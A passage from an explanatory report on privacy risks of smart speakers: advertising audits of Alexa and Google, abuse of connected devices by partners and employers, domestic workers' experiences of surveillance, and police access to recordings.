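| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Religion and spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 |
| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 |
| Wine and beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |
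| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | – |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and the researchers adjusted it for nine comparisons. By the usual standard of 0.05, six personas received significantly higher bids than the control. The effect was largest for the pets persona, for which a randomly chosen bid would be higher than a randomly chosen control bid about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

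The median bid doubled for most personas. This summarizes the result better than the claim, often repeated in newspapers and later papers, that bids were up to 30 times higher. That figure comes from comparing the highest bids for the health and fitness persona with the control's average bid, and that persona's bids were not significantly higher overall.

The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each persona. Amazon listed advertising interests for three of the nine. Some matched the persona, such as fashion for the fashion persona, but the health and fitness persona got electronics and DIY tools. Few of the advertisements looked personalised. An advertisement for a dehumidifier appeared seven times, and only to the health and fitness persona, which had used a skill that reports air quality. The researchers checked 79 advertisements from companies whose skills a persona had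 installed, and none appeared only to that persona.

### Amazon's response

Amazon told The Verge that "we do not share Alexa requests with advertising networks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Find Amazon Uses Alexa Voice Data To Target You With Ads*. It also said it did not sell customers' personal information. But it confirmed that if a customer asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may influence the ads Amazon shows them, on its own site and on others where it places ads.

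The denial and the admission are compatible, because Amazon can use the fact that someone ordered paper towels without analysing the audio of the request or giving an advertiser the transcript. The difference may not matter much to the customer, since what she said at home still affects what she sees online. After the researchers released their findings, Amazon updated its Alexa privacy pages to explain that it used Alexa interactions for advertising. The audit also led to a class action, *Gray v. Amazon.com*.

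### What the audit cannot show

Iqbal and colleagues' evidence that Amazon passes Alexa data to other companies is weaker. They found that 41 third parties matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's, a practice called cookie syncing, and that these companies synced with 247 more. Cookie syncing helps companies recognise the same browser, but it does not show that they exchanged anything about Alexa requests. Amazon's syncing partners tended to bid more than other advertisers, but their average bid was also three times higher for the control persona. That persona had no skill use for Amazon to share, so something else must explain at least some of the gap.

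The skills' own role is unclear too. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon's servers and only 31 contacted third parties, some of which provided advertising or tracking services. Three personas had skills that contacted no third parties, yet they still received higher typical bids than the control. This suggests that Amazon was the main source of the information. Developers' privacy policies add little, since the researchers could open policies for only 188 of the skills, and 129 of those did not mention Alexa or Amazon.

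Each persona was a single account, and all nine were compared with the same control. If the control account had received unusually low bids for an unrelated reason, all the others would have looked more valuable. This is less likely because bids did not clearly differ before the personas spoke to their skills, but repeating the experiment with several accounts for each interest would be a stronger test. The personas also spoke only scripted commands and did not answer follow-up questions. Real users reveal more, but they browse and shop elsewhere too, which makes it harder to trace an advertisement back to a smart speaker.

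For vulnerable people, the experiment's most important limitation is that its personas differed in their interests but not in their personal characteristics. They all used computer-generated speech, so the experiment could not show whether an accent or an elderly voice changes the advertisements someone gets.

### Later audits

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Privacy*, extended this kind of test to Google Assistant and Siri. They created new accounts, used each one to ask questions that suited a particular persona, and checked the companies' own data-access tools to see which labels appeared in its profile. On Alexa, shopping requests always produced the expected labels, and general questions never did. Google's labels covered only some of the personas' traits and were often wrong, while Apple assigned none.

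The Alexa result fits Amazon's explanation that purchases inform advertising. A person who asks Alexa what causes gout may reveal as much as one who orders a cushion for a foot with gout, but the evidence of profiling concerns purchases. Still, Khezresmaeilzadeh et al. could see only the labels that the companies disclosed, so a company may have made inferences about a user even if the profile it disclosed was empty.

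*From Speech to Data* (2024) tested whether Google uses the sound of a person's voice to profile them. The researchers built a profile for each persona, then gave a Google speaker commands that revealed no interests, in a voice that did not match the persona. In some cases, five of the eight categories that Google uses to personalise advertisements changed afterwards. This is the most direct evidence of voice-based profiling, but the cause is hard to establish because Google's profiles can change by themselves. In *Aging in Place with Google and Amazon Smart Speakers* (2023), Percy Campbell saw a profile lose some interests and gain others over two weeks when nobody used the account.

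To separate the effect of a voice from such changes, researchers need to track both the labels and the advertisements that each account receives. In *From Voice to Ads*, Le, Baldesi and colleagues (2025) designed an audit of voice-based advertising that uses both. Their dataset includes the advertisements and the audience lists that Amazon provided for each simulated user (UCI Networking Group, *FromVoiceToAds*).

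Advertising on the speakers themselves is also developing. Amazon gives Alexa users an advertising ID and lets developers put advertisements in some skills, according to *Analyzing Ad Prevalence, Characteristics, and Compliance in Alexa Skills*. EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+* suggests that the new assistant could allow "deeply targeted advertising" because people use it throughout the home. This is a business forecast, and the audits of the older Alexa cannot show whether it has come true.

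### Advertisements that follow older users

Starting in April 2022, Percy Campbell ran a small audit for her doctorate at the University of Victoria in Canada. She invented four older smart speaker users. Gillian (82), Darlene (72) and Ronald (66) used a Google Nest Hub, and Eve (83) used an Amazon Echo Show 5. Between them they asked about essential tremor, electric scooters and improving their memory, and tried health apps on the speakers. Percy Campbell noted the advertisements on the devices, in Gmail and on news websites.

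Most of the advertisements had no obvious connection with anything the users had said. Credit cards, meal kits and expensive flats came up repeatedly, and Darlene's account received several of the same advertisements before she had used the speaker. The clearest link was on the Nest Hub's screen, where questions about memory brought up sponsored articles from the Mayo Clinic and Alzheimer's organisations. Google could have chosen these from the question alone, without a profile of the person asking. Gillian did not then see advertisements about memory loss elsewhere on the web.

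Only Ronald saw advertisements for "senior living" apartments. Google bars advertisers from targeting housing by age in Canada and the United States, so Percy Campbell suggests that the advertisements may have broken its rules, unless people of all ages saw them. She could not check this because she had no younger user for comparison. Age alone does not explain why only Ronald saw them, since he was the youngest of the four and Google had put them all in its "65+" category.

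The Google profiles mixed plausible guesses with other people's interests. Within three days, Google had added a high income, a bachelor's degree and an interest in convertibles to Ronald's profile. Some users' profiles listed pet food and DJ equipment, which matched searches by others in Percy Campbell's household, and soccer, which may have come from upstairs neighbours who shared the wifi. If other people's browsing on the same wifi did affect these profiles, a live-in carer's browsing could shape the profile of the person she looks after, and vice versa.

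Amazon returned an empty advertising profile for Eve. Percy Campbell thought this might mean that Amazon doesn't profile people over 65 the way it profiles younger adults, because its marketing material focused on users aged 64 and under. But Amazon had also listed no interests for six of Iqbal and colleagues' nine personas, so an empty profile may have little to do with age.

### Patents on emotion and illness

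Percy Campbell describes a 2016 patent from Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a system that would analyse sounds in the home. It could tell whether running water came from a sink or a toilet to help it notice unusual behaviour, and it could infer someone's emotions from their voice. The patent includes one flow diagram for detecting emotions and another for monitoring medical symptoms, but it does not prove that Alphabet uses such a system.

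These diagrams show that Alphabet's inventors had considered inferring emotion at home and that the company wanted legal rights over their method. A company can patent an invention without building or selling it, so the patent does not show that Google's speakers infer emotion or that the method works. Better evidence would be an emotion label in a user's data, a statement from Google, or an experiment in which advertisements changed with the user's mood. None of the profile categories that Percy Campbell lists is an emotion or a diagnosis.

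Iqbal and colleagues noted in 2022 that Amazon had a patent for using physical and emotional characteristics of the voice in advertising, for instance to offer cough drops to someone with a cold. In the 2023 version of their paper, they added that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings to target advertisements at that time. But marketing executives interviewed for The Conversation's *Shhhh, they're listening* expected voice profiling to become part of their dealings with customers within about a decade.

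### Whether advertisers target marginalised groups

Amazon has confirmed that it has used Alexa requests for advertising, and two audits support this. There is much less evidence that anyone uses smart speakers to target people because they belong to a marginalised group.

The religion persona comes closest to a test. It received significantly higher bids than the control, so some advertisers may have found it commercially valuable. But it combined skills from different religions, including Islamic prayer times and the rosary, and Amazon listed no religious interest for it. The repeated advertisements shown only to this persona were for a wifi router, a Kindle and Swarovski jewellery. None of this shows that advertisers were targeting Muslims or Catholics. The evidence on older people is even weaker, because it comes from four invented users, with no younger users for comparison. Neither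 audit tried to simulate migrants, disabled people or people in abusive relationships.

Advertising systems could also discriminate without anyone choosing a group to target. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* warns that these systems may pick up demographic traits from other data, even when their rules forbid targeting by those traits. Earlier researchers showed that job advertisements on Facebook could still reach audiences that differed by protected characteristics. Alexa purchases could feed into such a system like any other purchases, though nobody has measured how much they add.

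The harm may then come from advertisements that people never see. If advertisers consider older people unprofitable, an 80-year-old might miss an offer that a younger neighbour gets. Researchers could test this by creating several accounts for each age group, making identical requests from every account and comparing the offers each one receives.

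## Partners and employers who control the device

A partner or employer who can see a smart speaker's history knows whose voice is in it and where she goes each week, and can confront her the same day about what they find. An advertiser with data from the same device may know little more about her than that she likes pets.

### What the account holder controls

Besides seeing the history and changing the settings, the account holder can use some of a smart speaker's functions from outside the home. Other residents may not know these functions exist. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research by Geeng and Roesner, which found that the person who installs smart home devices has the most control over them and may deliberately restrict what other residents can do. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of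 Washington made the same distinction in *Garner* when it divided the plaintiffs into registrants and non-registrants.

Access depends on the account and has little to do with who lives in the house. A woman can live with an Echo for years without being able to open its history, while a husband who has moved out may keep all the access he had before, even if she changes the locks.

One form of remote access is Alexa's Drop In feature, which Amazon designed as an intercom. A parent can use it to speak through the kitchen Echo from somewhere else and hear the reply. The Echo accepts the call automatically, so the caller can also listen without speaking. It chimes and flashes a green light when this happens, but someone in the next room may miss both, and someone who notices them may not know what they mean. Drop In can pick up anyone in the room, including a cleaner who never speaks to Alexa.

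The account holder can be exposed too. *Abuse Vectors*, a companion study by Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, describes a man who put his Echo in a living room he shared with roommates and later learned that they could access and change his calendar and reminders through the speaker. He could unlink his calendar at any time, but his roommates could do little about his access to their requests except ask him not to look.

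### Abuse through connected devices

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of devices or accounts to monitor, harass or control another person. Victims often do not report cases that involve smart devices, and no authority keeps a database of them, so for *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson and colleagues looked for cases on the web. In October 2021 they ran 25,000 Google searches about using smart devices to spy on or harass someone, and collected 70,399 different pages. They used a simple classifier to discard most of the irrelevant pages and examined 320 by hand, of which 162 discussed deliberate abuse through a smart device.

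The pages included news stories, advertisements for spying gadgets, requests for help from victims and posts by people who wanted to spy on somebody. They covered 32 types of device. About three-quarters mentioned intimate partners as targets, and eight pages mentioned hired workers such as nannies and maids. Video surveillance was the most common form of spying, appearing on 94 pages. Fourteen pages discussed the dangers of Drop In. When the researchers repeated the search with DuckDuckGo, they found only one new method, which used a smart speaker.

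Some of the people doing the monitoring did not seem to think of it as abuse, and may have felt entitled to look because they believed they had been wronged. One woman searched her Echo's command history for evidence that her partner was unfaithful, and 14 pages recommended hidden cameras for catching a cheating spouse.

The researchers sort abuse through smart devices into covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing and intended use. They list smart speakers under unauthorised access and repurposing, but not under covert spying, which involves hidden devices. Unauthorised access would include an ex-partner still using an account he should have given up, and repurposing would include listening in through an intercom. They put security cameras under intended use because the cameras are made for watching people. Amazon's Echo Studio with a camera would probably belong there too.

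The researchers did not check whether every story was true or every method worked, and some pages only speculated about what an abuser might do. They also searched in English and looked specifically for pages of this kind. The counts therefore show which methods people discuss online, not how often anyone uses them.

### What survivors and advocates described

The interviews that Stephenson and colleagues published in 2023 are better evidence of what abusers have actually done. Between June 2022 and April 2023, the researchers spoke to three survivors and 17 advocates at eight American victim services. The advocates, who included case managers and lawyers, had nearly nine years' experience on average. The 20 participants described 39 instances of abuse, but one relationship could account for several, because the researchers counted each combination of victim, device and type of abuse separately.

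| What the abuser did | Devices | Participants who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed someone with a hidden tracker | AirTags, GPS trackers, Bluetooth earbuds | 14 |
| Watched through a hidden camera | Cameras | 13 |
| Watched through a device the survivor knew about | Cameras, video doorbells, baby monitors | 11 |
| Disturbed the survivor's home | Thermostats, lights, televisions, smart speakers, baby monitors | 7 |
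| Followed movements through activity logs | Alarm systems, garage doors, smart lights | 5 |
| Kept watching after moving out | Cameras, video doorbells | 4 |
| Monitored data and activity | Smart televisions, routers, smart speakers | 3 |
| Cut off access to devices or the house | Smart locks and other devices | 2 |
| Followed a car through its app | Smart car | 1 |

Few of the cases involved smart speakers, but those that did were serious. One abuser used a smart speaker to find out when the survivor would be at the grocery store, then confronted her there. He did not need a recorded conversation to do this, since a calendar entry or a reminder would have been enough.

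In another case, a court had barred a man from the family home, but he kept accessing recordings from the Alexa device inside and used the account to send deliveries to the house. The advocate who described the case said the authorities charged him with many more counts of bail jumping, the offence of breaking his release conditions. One survivor found out by accident that an abuser was connected to the smart speaker, when his contacts appeared on it.

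These accounts are mostly second-hand. Nearly all the participants were women, most were white, and most worked or sought help in the Midwest. The researchers point out that people may misremember details, and that survivors of colour and LGBTQ+ survivors may face barriers that did not come up in the interviews.

### Finding out who is listening

Stephenson and colleagues list 21 barriers to identifying or stopping this kind of abuse, the first of which is a lack of proof. If the woman who asked for a clinic reminder finds that her partner knows about the appointment, she may suspect the speaker, but he could also have seen a letter from the clinic. Smart devices typically do not show which user did what, so even if she got into the account, she might learn what he could have read but not whether he read it.

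An advocate described the same difficulty in the case of a woman whose partner was harassing her through a smart thermostat. She had no proof that he was changing the temperature, though nobody else had control of it. Some devices do keep records of use. Ring's video doorbells logged when somebody watched the live picture, at least for paying subscribers, but the log did not name the viewer, and any user could delete it.

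A survivor may not suspect the device. About half of the participants said that smart devices fade into the background at home, and one advocate found that her clients were less alarmed by a camera than by a tracker on their car. Abusers also lie about their access to devices. One survivor stopped worrying about the family's Ring doorbell because her partner told her he could not see it on his phone, but she later found his phone listed in the settings as an authorised device.

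Survivors without proof find it harder to get help. Victim services have limited time, and the advocates had often received little training in smart devices. Some could only search the web for instructions while the client was on the phone. One survivor had tried to leave a home full of cameras and alarms, and had no evidence of what was happening. She felt that nobody cared unless she had visible injuries.

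### Cutting off access

An abuser who lives in the house will probably notice if a survivor unplugs the speaker, and he may get an email if she removes him from the account. About half of the participants raised this problem. The abuser might reverse the change, buy a replacement or become violent, so some survivors leave the device alone and watch what they say near it. An advocate described this as the only option when the survivor's life is in danger. A survivor who has already left may be able to act more freely, though by then the device may also be useful as evidence.

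Removing somebody's access can also be technically confusing. A survivor has to know that an Alexa device may be connected both to an individual's account and to an Amazon Household, a group of accounts that share some services. One survivor who followed online instructions for a smart speaker found that the menu names had changed, probably because of an update. A friend spent a couple of hours changing her wifi password and reconnecting her other devices.

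Sometimes company rules or the law prevent a survivor from taking control of the devices in her home. The same survivor was living in the former family home with her children, and her own Amazon account was connected to all the smart devices there. But the doorbell was registered to her partner's Ring account, and Amazon told her that it could not unlink it without his password. She also learned that the divorce court would have to decide who owned the smart light bulbs. Making transfers easy would also be dangerous, because an abuser could pretend to be the victim and ask support staff to transfer a device to him. But a rule that always favours the registered account gives an advantage to whoever set up the devices.

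Stephenson and colleagues recommend that manufacturers keep logs that name each user and that nobody can delete, though they acknowledge that abusers already use activity logs to track people. If the woman's speaker recorded that her partner had opened the history at ten in the evening, she would have proof, but the same log might show him that she had checked. The researchers also propose giving every resident control of a home's devices and removing the access of anyone who has moved out, which would lock out the husband whose account still works.

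### How common it is

There is no good estimate of how many people abuse a partner through a smart speaker. According to US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited in *Abuse Vectors*, one in three American women and one in four men have experienced physical abuse by an intimate partner, but those figures include violence that involved no technology. Most figures for technology-facilitated abuse are also too broad, because they cover phones, email and social media as well as devices in the home.

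In their 2023 interview study, Stephenson and colleagues wrote that abuse through connected devices was still less common than other technology-facilitated abuse. Smart speakers also came up less often than cameras in both of their studies. This may be partly because a partner can read a voice history without leaving any evidence, whereas a hidden camera is obvious evidence once somebody finds it. Existing research shows that abusers have used smart speakers in several ways, but not whether this happens in one abusive relationship in ten or one in a thousand.

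### The Washington protection order

On 9 November 2026, the Washington State Court of Appeals upheld a five-year domestic violence protection order against a man who had allegedly connected to an Alexa smart speaker in his former wife's home, according to Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026). This was part of several years of alleged stalking. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts.

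The couple married in 2006 and had a son. In December 2020, according to court records, the husband strangled his wife during an argument. When she tried to have their son phone for help, her husband covered her mouth. He later pleaded guilty to fourth-degree assault, moved out and filed for divorce. In September 2021, a criminal court ordered him not to contact her or come within 1,000 feet of her home.

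In October, he allegedly learned from her credit card purchases that she was out of town and went to the house to do yard work. In November, he allegedly used Drop In on the Alexa device inside the house, got into her email account and changed the password.

Tech Times UK notes that the judgment does not establish what he heard through the device or how he still had access to it. Drop In works on a user's own devices and on those of people who have given the user permission in advance. He may therefore have kept an account or a permission from the marriage that nobody had removed, or used her login details. Either way, an order that kept him 1,000 feet from the house could not by itself disconnect him from a speaker in it. A restraining order can make someone leave a home without explicitly requiring him to give up control of its devices, and one of the survivors whom Stephenson and colleagues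 interviewed had complained about this.

Much of the alleged stalking took place in person. The woman said that her former husband followed her car, hid in bushes to watch her, sent anonymous packages and waited at a Starbucks she often visited. An earlier restraining order was due to expire in September 2025, and as the date approached he began posting online about his plan to "outlive" her. She applied for a new order that month. In November, a court commissioner found that he had continued to monitor her after the criminal case ended, and granted an order that protects her until 25 November 2030.

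The allegation about Alexa has not led to a criminal conviction. Prosecutors dropped three charges of violating the no-contact order as part of a plea agreement, and the City of Seattle later dismissed a stalking charge without official explanation. But a protection order is civil and does not require a conviction. Clallam County Superior Court's *Petition for Protection Order* (2026), a form used in Washington, lists stalking and unlawful harassment by a partner among the grounds for a domestic violence order. The law firm Blair Kim explains in *Coercive Control and Protection Orders in Washington* that a documented pattern of controlling behaviour can be enough even without a recent physical assault.

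This approach suits abuse through devices, because a single look at someone's voice history may seem trivial to a judge who doesn't also know about the credit card and the packages. But the pattern has to be documented, and a survivor who can describe a man outside a Starbucks may have no record of him connecting to her speaker.

### Whether owning the device is a defence

Several of the advocates thought American law did little to stop people from using their own devices to watch a partner. One said such surveillance might support a restraining order but would not be a crime. Stephenson and colleagues are not lawyers and did not check these claims, and whether the surveillance is illegal likely depends on the state and on what the person did. *Abuse Vectors* mentions a man convicted of eavesdropping through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled a smart home.

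A court can punish a spouse for using a household device to gather evidence, even when the evidence is good. Alston (2026) reports in *Man Wins $16,000 Proving Wife's Affair* that a man in Taiwan used his robot vacuum's camera to record his wife with another man and won about $16,000 in civil damages over the affair. In August 2026, the Taoyuan District Court sentenced him to five months in prison for deliberately recording private images without consent, ruling that marriage did not override his wife's right to privacy. The case concerned a camera and intimate images, so it does not settle whether a court would punish a husband who only read requests that Alexa had already stored.

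### Domestic workers, cameras and speakers

Employers usually have a more respectable reason to monitor someone than a jealous husband does. A worker can in principle negotiate the terms before she starts, but many domestic workers have little bargaining power. More than 44% of domestic workers in Britain report privacy issues at work, according to a figure that He and colleagues cite. The figure does not show how many of these issues involved a smart speaker.

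He and colleagues spoke to 18 participants for an average of 74 minutes each. They recruited people who regularly used at least one device with AI features both at work and at home, so their findings probably describe households that are better equipped than average. They did not interview any employers or inspect any devices.

All 18 participants worried about cameras. One live-in nanny had previously worked in a house with a camera in her bedroom. Another worker, P15, described a camera turning towards her while she held a crying baby. The camera could detect crying, and workers feared that employers would use crying alerts to judge how quickly they responded. Some turned their backs to cameras, lowered their voices or avoided personal conversations near cameras and speakers.

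The participants said less about speakers, and P15 gave much of the most detailed testimony. In earlier research by Abu-Salma and colleagues, domestic workers were generally comfortable with smart speakers and televisions but uneasy about indoor cameras. This makes sense if a worker thinks a speaker records only requests. A camera can show an employer that she sat down for twenty minutes, whereas a request for the weather forecast reveals little about how hard she works.

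But workers can be comfortable with a device because they do not know everything it does. A nanny who has never heard of Drop In has no reason to worry about it. Another earlier study, by Choe and colleagues, found that people were more reluctant to tell domestic workers about their smart devices than to tell family or friends. Workers' greater dislike of cameras is therefore good evidence of how they experience their workplaces, but weaker evidence of how much risk each device poses.

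### Employers' reasons and workers' replies

A parent who leaves a baby with someone she met last month may want to monitor that person because the baby can't tell her how the day went. Employers may also have valuables in the house or worry about a frail relative. When workers asked for cameras to be moved, some employers refused, citing security.

Many of the workers accepted part of this argument, saying that cameras could improve the care of children and older people, show that they had done their work, and settle disputes. One participant, P7, thought a recording might protect both worker and child if they remembered an incident differently. Another felt "100% secure" working in a government official's home, which had bodyguards and more than 20 smart cameras. Ju and colleagues had earlier found that workers were more accepting of nanny cams during the pandemic, particularly if they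 got on well with their employers.

The workers mostly asked employers to tell them what a device monitored and why, to leave them somewhere to rest without surveillance, and not to post footage of them on social media. One worker persuaded an employer to move a camera from the bedroom to the living room. Granting such requests need not defeat the purpose of monitoring, since a camera in the playroom can help protect a child without another in the nanny's bedroom.

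Monitoring may also make care worse. P15 said that under surveillance "you start to act for the camera", and Johnson and colleagues found in Hong Kong that monitoring intended to keep people safe could erode workers' trust and affect the quality of care. A nanny who fears that her employer will misread a clip might comfort a child in the way that looks best on video. There is too little evidence to say how often this happens, but an employer who justifies monitoring by the child's safety has to consider the possibility.

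The safety argument is weaker for a smart speaker's history than for a camera. A list of songs and questions gives a parent almost no information about how the nanny treated the child. The parent would learn more by listening live, but would also hear the nanny's phone calls to her family. A baby monitor can do the same job, and the nanny will at least know what it is for.

Some employers also asked workers to monitor what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, said to smart speakers. One worker, P15, felt that reviewing a child's requests intruded on the child's privacy as well as her own. Workers had no clear rules on what to look for, but feared their employers would blame them if something went wrong.

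### Records that outlast the job

Some domestic workers found traces of previous workers on an employer's smart speaker, including stored voice histories. One worker (P15) found a previous worker's name and wondered, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" The employer keeps the account after a worker leaves, and it may still hold her requests, her voiceprint and anything the speaker recorded when it activated by mistake. An abusive partner who moves out after a separation may also keep the account.

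He and colleagues call such information orphaned data. The workers' accounts show that it existed in some homes, and an account holder can technically read or play back whatever is in the history. The workers feared that employers would replay their recordings after they left or use them in a dispute. None of the accounts describes an employer doing either with a former worker's voice recordings.

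One participant, P18, thought the system should automatically remove a worker's behavioural records when the job ended. The researchers recommend that devices delete or anonymise a worker's data when employment ends or the account holder removes her profile. This would work best for a live-in nanny with her own profile. A cleaner who comes once a week may have no profile to remove, and the system may be unable to reliably pick out her voice in the family's recordings. Automatically deleting everyone's recordings after a set period would probably protect her better, though the employer would have to turn that setting on.

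### Agencies and contracts

Workers could settle many of these questions in their contracts, but the participants' contracts rarely said what data devices would collect or how long employers would keep it. Some used vague terms such as "CCTV" or "security systems", which could include a camera that detects sounds. Few workers would guess that such a term also covered a kitchen speaker. The nanny who had found a camera in her bedroom said her contract had not mentioned cameras, and that her employer had also broken promises about days off.

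He and colleagues place much of the responsibility on the agencies that recruit workers, draft contracts and handle complaints. One worker said that many agencies took 20% to 30% of the first month's salary and mostly listened to the families who were their clients. Another asked for privacy training and learned that it was not part of the service. Objecting could have serious consequences for migrants. P15 and the nanny with the camera in her bedroom both felt unable to refuse a placement with intrusive monitoring because they might lose the job, endanger their visa or end up on a blacklist.

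The researchers classify agencies as adversaries, security researchers' term for anyone who threatens the people or information they want to protect. The workers' testimony supports the claim that some agencies left them without help. It is less clear that agencies deliberately extend employers' surveillance, since the researchers heard only the workers' side, and an agency may not know which devices a family has.

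According to He and colleagues, British data protection rules already require employers to tell workers about monitoring, explain its purpose and avoid excessive surveillance. Few of the workers' experiences matched these rules. The International Labour Organization's Domestic Workers Convention also covers privacy for live-in workers, but the United Kingdom has not ratified it. The researchers want agencies to specify in contracts whether and where a family uses smart devices, what data the devices collect and when the family will delete it, ideally in the worker's first language. Agencies could do this without any changes by manufacturers, but a worker who depends on her employer for a visa might still be afraid to enforce the contract.

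### When domestic workers own the devices

In their own homes, most participants could choose and configure devices, and several did so with their employers' practices in mind. P15 restricted access to a camera and turned off its facial recognition after seeing employers share footage without telling anyone. Some told visitors about their cameras or pointed the cameras away from neighbours. Others distrusted voice assistants because they sometimes activated unexpectedly, even with listening features switched off. P15 avoided voice assistants or kept them in shared rooms, and did not want one in the bedroom.

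The participants were describing their own behavior, and people tend to present themselves as considerate hosts. Few understood in detail how their devices handled data, so some may have recorded more than they thought. Still, the same people who could do little about an employer's speaker made careful decisions about their own, which suggests that at work they lacked control more than interest in privacy.

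Participants whose families owned a device did not always control it. In many of their households, men managed the settings and permissions, while women had little say over devices that recorded them. P7's father had bought the family's cameras, and only he could manage, delete or share the recordings. At work, P7 turned away from the employer's camera to send a text in private.

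## Access by police and states

P7's father could keep the family's camera recordings from his wife and children and could also refuse to give them to police, but police could then seek them from the company that stored them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wrote in 2021 that even if a user of Amazon's Ring cameras refuses to share footage, police can take a warrant to Amazon. Police can do the same for a smart speaker's recordings while they are on the company's servers.

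A state can also collect voices without using a household device. China's police have built a voiceprint database with help from a company that makes a voice assistant for phones. The evidence from China concerns police stations and telephone calls, whereas police in the United States and Britain have used smart speaker recordings in homicide cases.

### What police can demand in the United States

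American companies distinguish between the content of a customer's files and facts about the account. Amazon (2016) explained in its *Information Request Report* that it gave out only non-content information in response to a subpoena. A court, lawyer, law enforcement agency or grand jury can issue a subpoena, usually without close review by a judge. Police need a search warrant to obtain content. A court issues one if they show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime.

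Amazon's camera company Ring made the same distinction in the police guidelines it used before it changed its encryption in 2026. It classed a customer's name, address, billing details and some records of use as non-content, and videos as content. By that logic, the recording and the transcript of the woman asking about her clinic are both content.

| Route | Who decides | What police can get |
|---|---|---|
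| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Account details but no recordings |
| Search warrant | A court | Recordings and account details |
| Emergency request | The company | What the company agrees to disclose |
| Consent | The account holder | Anything the account holder can share |

The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets companies disclose information without delay when someone's life is in danger. Consumer Reports notes that Ring and other camera makers drew criticism in 2022 for using this emergency route to give footage to police without a warrant or the user's consent. In July 2022, Ring told US senator Ed Markey that it had done so 11 times so far that year.

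Police who do not yet have a warrant can ask a company to preserve data. Ring would keep it for 90 days, and for another 90 if police asked for an extension.

Ring's guidelines also promised to notify the account owner before disclosing a recording, unless the law forbade it or there were clear signs that someone had used the device illegally. In emergencies, Ring would notify the owner afterwards. A cleaner whose voice is in the recording would get no notice, and her employer could hand it over voluntarily without asking her.

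### How British police get data from an American company

Police outside the United States who want data from an American company have traditionally had to go through their own government, which then asks the US government. Ring directs them to mutual legal assistance treaties, under which the US Department of Justice handles the request. This can take months. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018 to speed up access to data held by service providers, according to *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a page from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. The act also allows agreements that let a foreign country send its orders directly to American companies. Britain's took effect in October 2022.

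A British officer who wants Alexa recordings can now apply to a judge under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019. In an ordinary criminal investigation, the judge needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an indictable offence (serious enough for the Crown Court), that the company holds the data, and that the data would be of substantial value to the case. Disclosure must also be in the public interest. The Home Office then serves the order on the company, which normally has seven days to comply. The UK-US agreement covers only serious crime, and Britain cannot use it to target people in the United States.

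### The Arkansas case

In November 2015, Victor Collins died in a hot tub at James Bates's house in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police charged Bates with murder. They seized his Echo and obtained a warrant for anything it had sent to Amazon over two days.

Amazon gave police account details and purchase records but withheld the recordings. In February 2017 it asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant covering the recordings, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered both what people ask Alexa and what Alexa answers. Courts had given similar protection to records of the books people buy. Amazon argued that the state should get the recordings only after showing that it had a compelling need for them and could not get the information elsewhere.

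The court never ruled on this, because Bates agreed in March 2017 to let Amazon release the recordings. That November, prosecutors dropped the charge, saying the evidence had more than one reasonable explanation. The case set no precedent, although it is famous as a fight over Alexa and privacy. It is also a poor guide to what happens to bystanders, because Bates could consent as the account holder, while any other guests that night had no equivalent choice.

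### Later cases

In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to produce two days of recordings from an Echo in a house where two women had been killed. The following year, police in Hallandale Beach, Florida, obtained Echo recordings with a warrant while investigating how Silvia Galva had died during an argument with her husband. Prosecutors in Wales used Alexa recordings as evidence against Daniel White, who murdered his wife Angie in Swansea in 2022.

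Two of these cases concern the deaths of women whose husbands came under investigation, so police access may sometimes help people whom a partner has harmed. But police are unlikely to find a recording of the crime itself unless somebody addressed the Echo. The figures in *Garner* imply 2.4 false wakes a month. If people talk near the speaker for four hours a day and false wakes happen only then, the chance of one during a particular ten-minute argument is about 1 in 300. Shouting or a lively television show might raise that chance. A recording of an ordinary request is more likely to be useful, since it can show, for example, that somebody was at home and awake at 3 a.m.

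### What the request figures count

Amazon processed 27,664 government requests for information in the second half of 2020, up from 3,282 in the first half, according to GRC World Forums (2021). Germany made 11,735 of them and Spain 5,209. The eightfold rise may partly reflect a change in how Amazon counted, since Germany alone made over three times as many requests as the total for the first half.

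The totals don't separate voice recordings from other data. HotHardware's *Amazon Says Law Enforcement Requests For Customer Data Soared During First Half* (2020) says the requests covered Amazon's shop and its Kindle and Fire tablets as well as Echo devices. A German request for the name of a stolen laptop's buyer therefore counts the same as an American request for Alexa recordings. International Business Times' *Amazon Transparency Report* reports that Amazon was complying with more requests as Alexa became more popular. Amazon's shop was growing too, so this is weak evidence that police were asking for more recordings.

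Google publishes more detail. *Google User Data Requests*, an unofficial display of the company's figures up to 2025, breaks them down by half-year, country and type of legal process. It gives the number of requests and accounts, and the share of requests for which Google disclosed something. American national security requests appear only as ranges. The only products counted separately are Google's business cloud services, so requests for email accounts and speaker histories are counted together. Neither company's figures show even roughly how often police ask for smart speaker recordings.

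The purpose of a request also matters, and totals don't show it. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, the company asks American state police to attest that their requests do not concern certain abortion-related matters, in line with a California law. For a woman in a state that bans abortion, a reminder about a clinic appointment could be much more dangerous than most things she says to a speaker. The attestation gives her some protection, but only if the officer describes the investigation honestly.

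### The dispute over Ring's encryption

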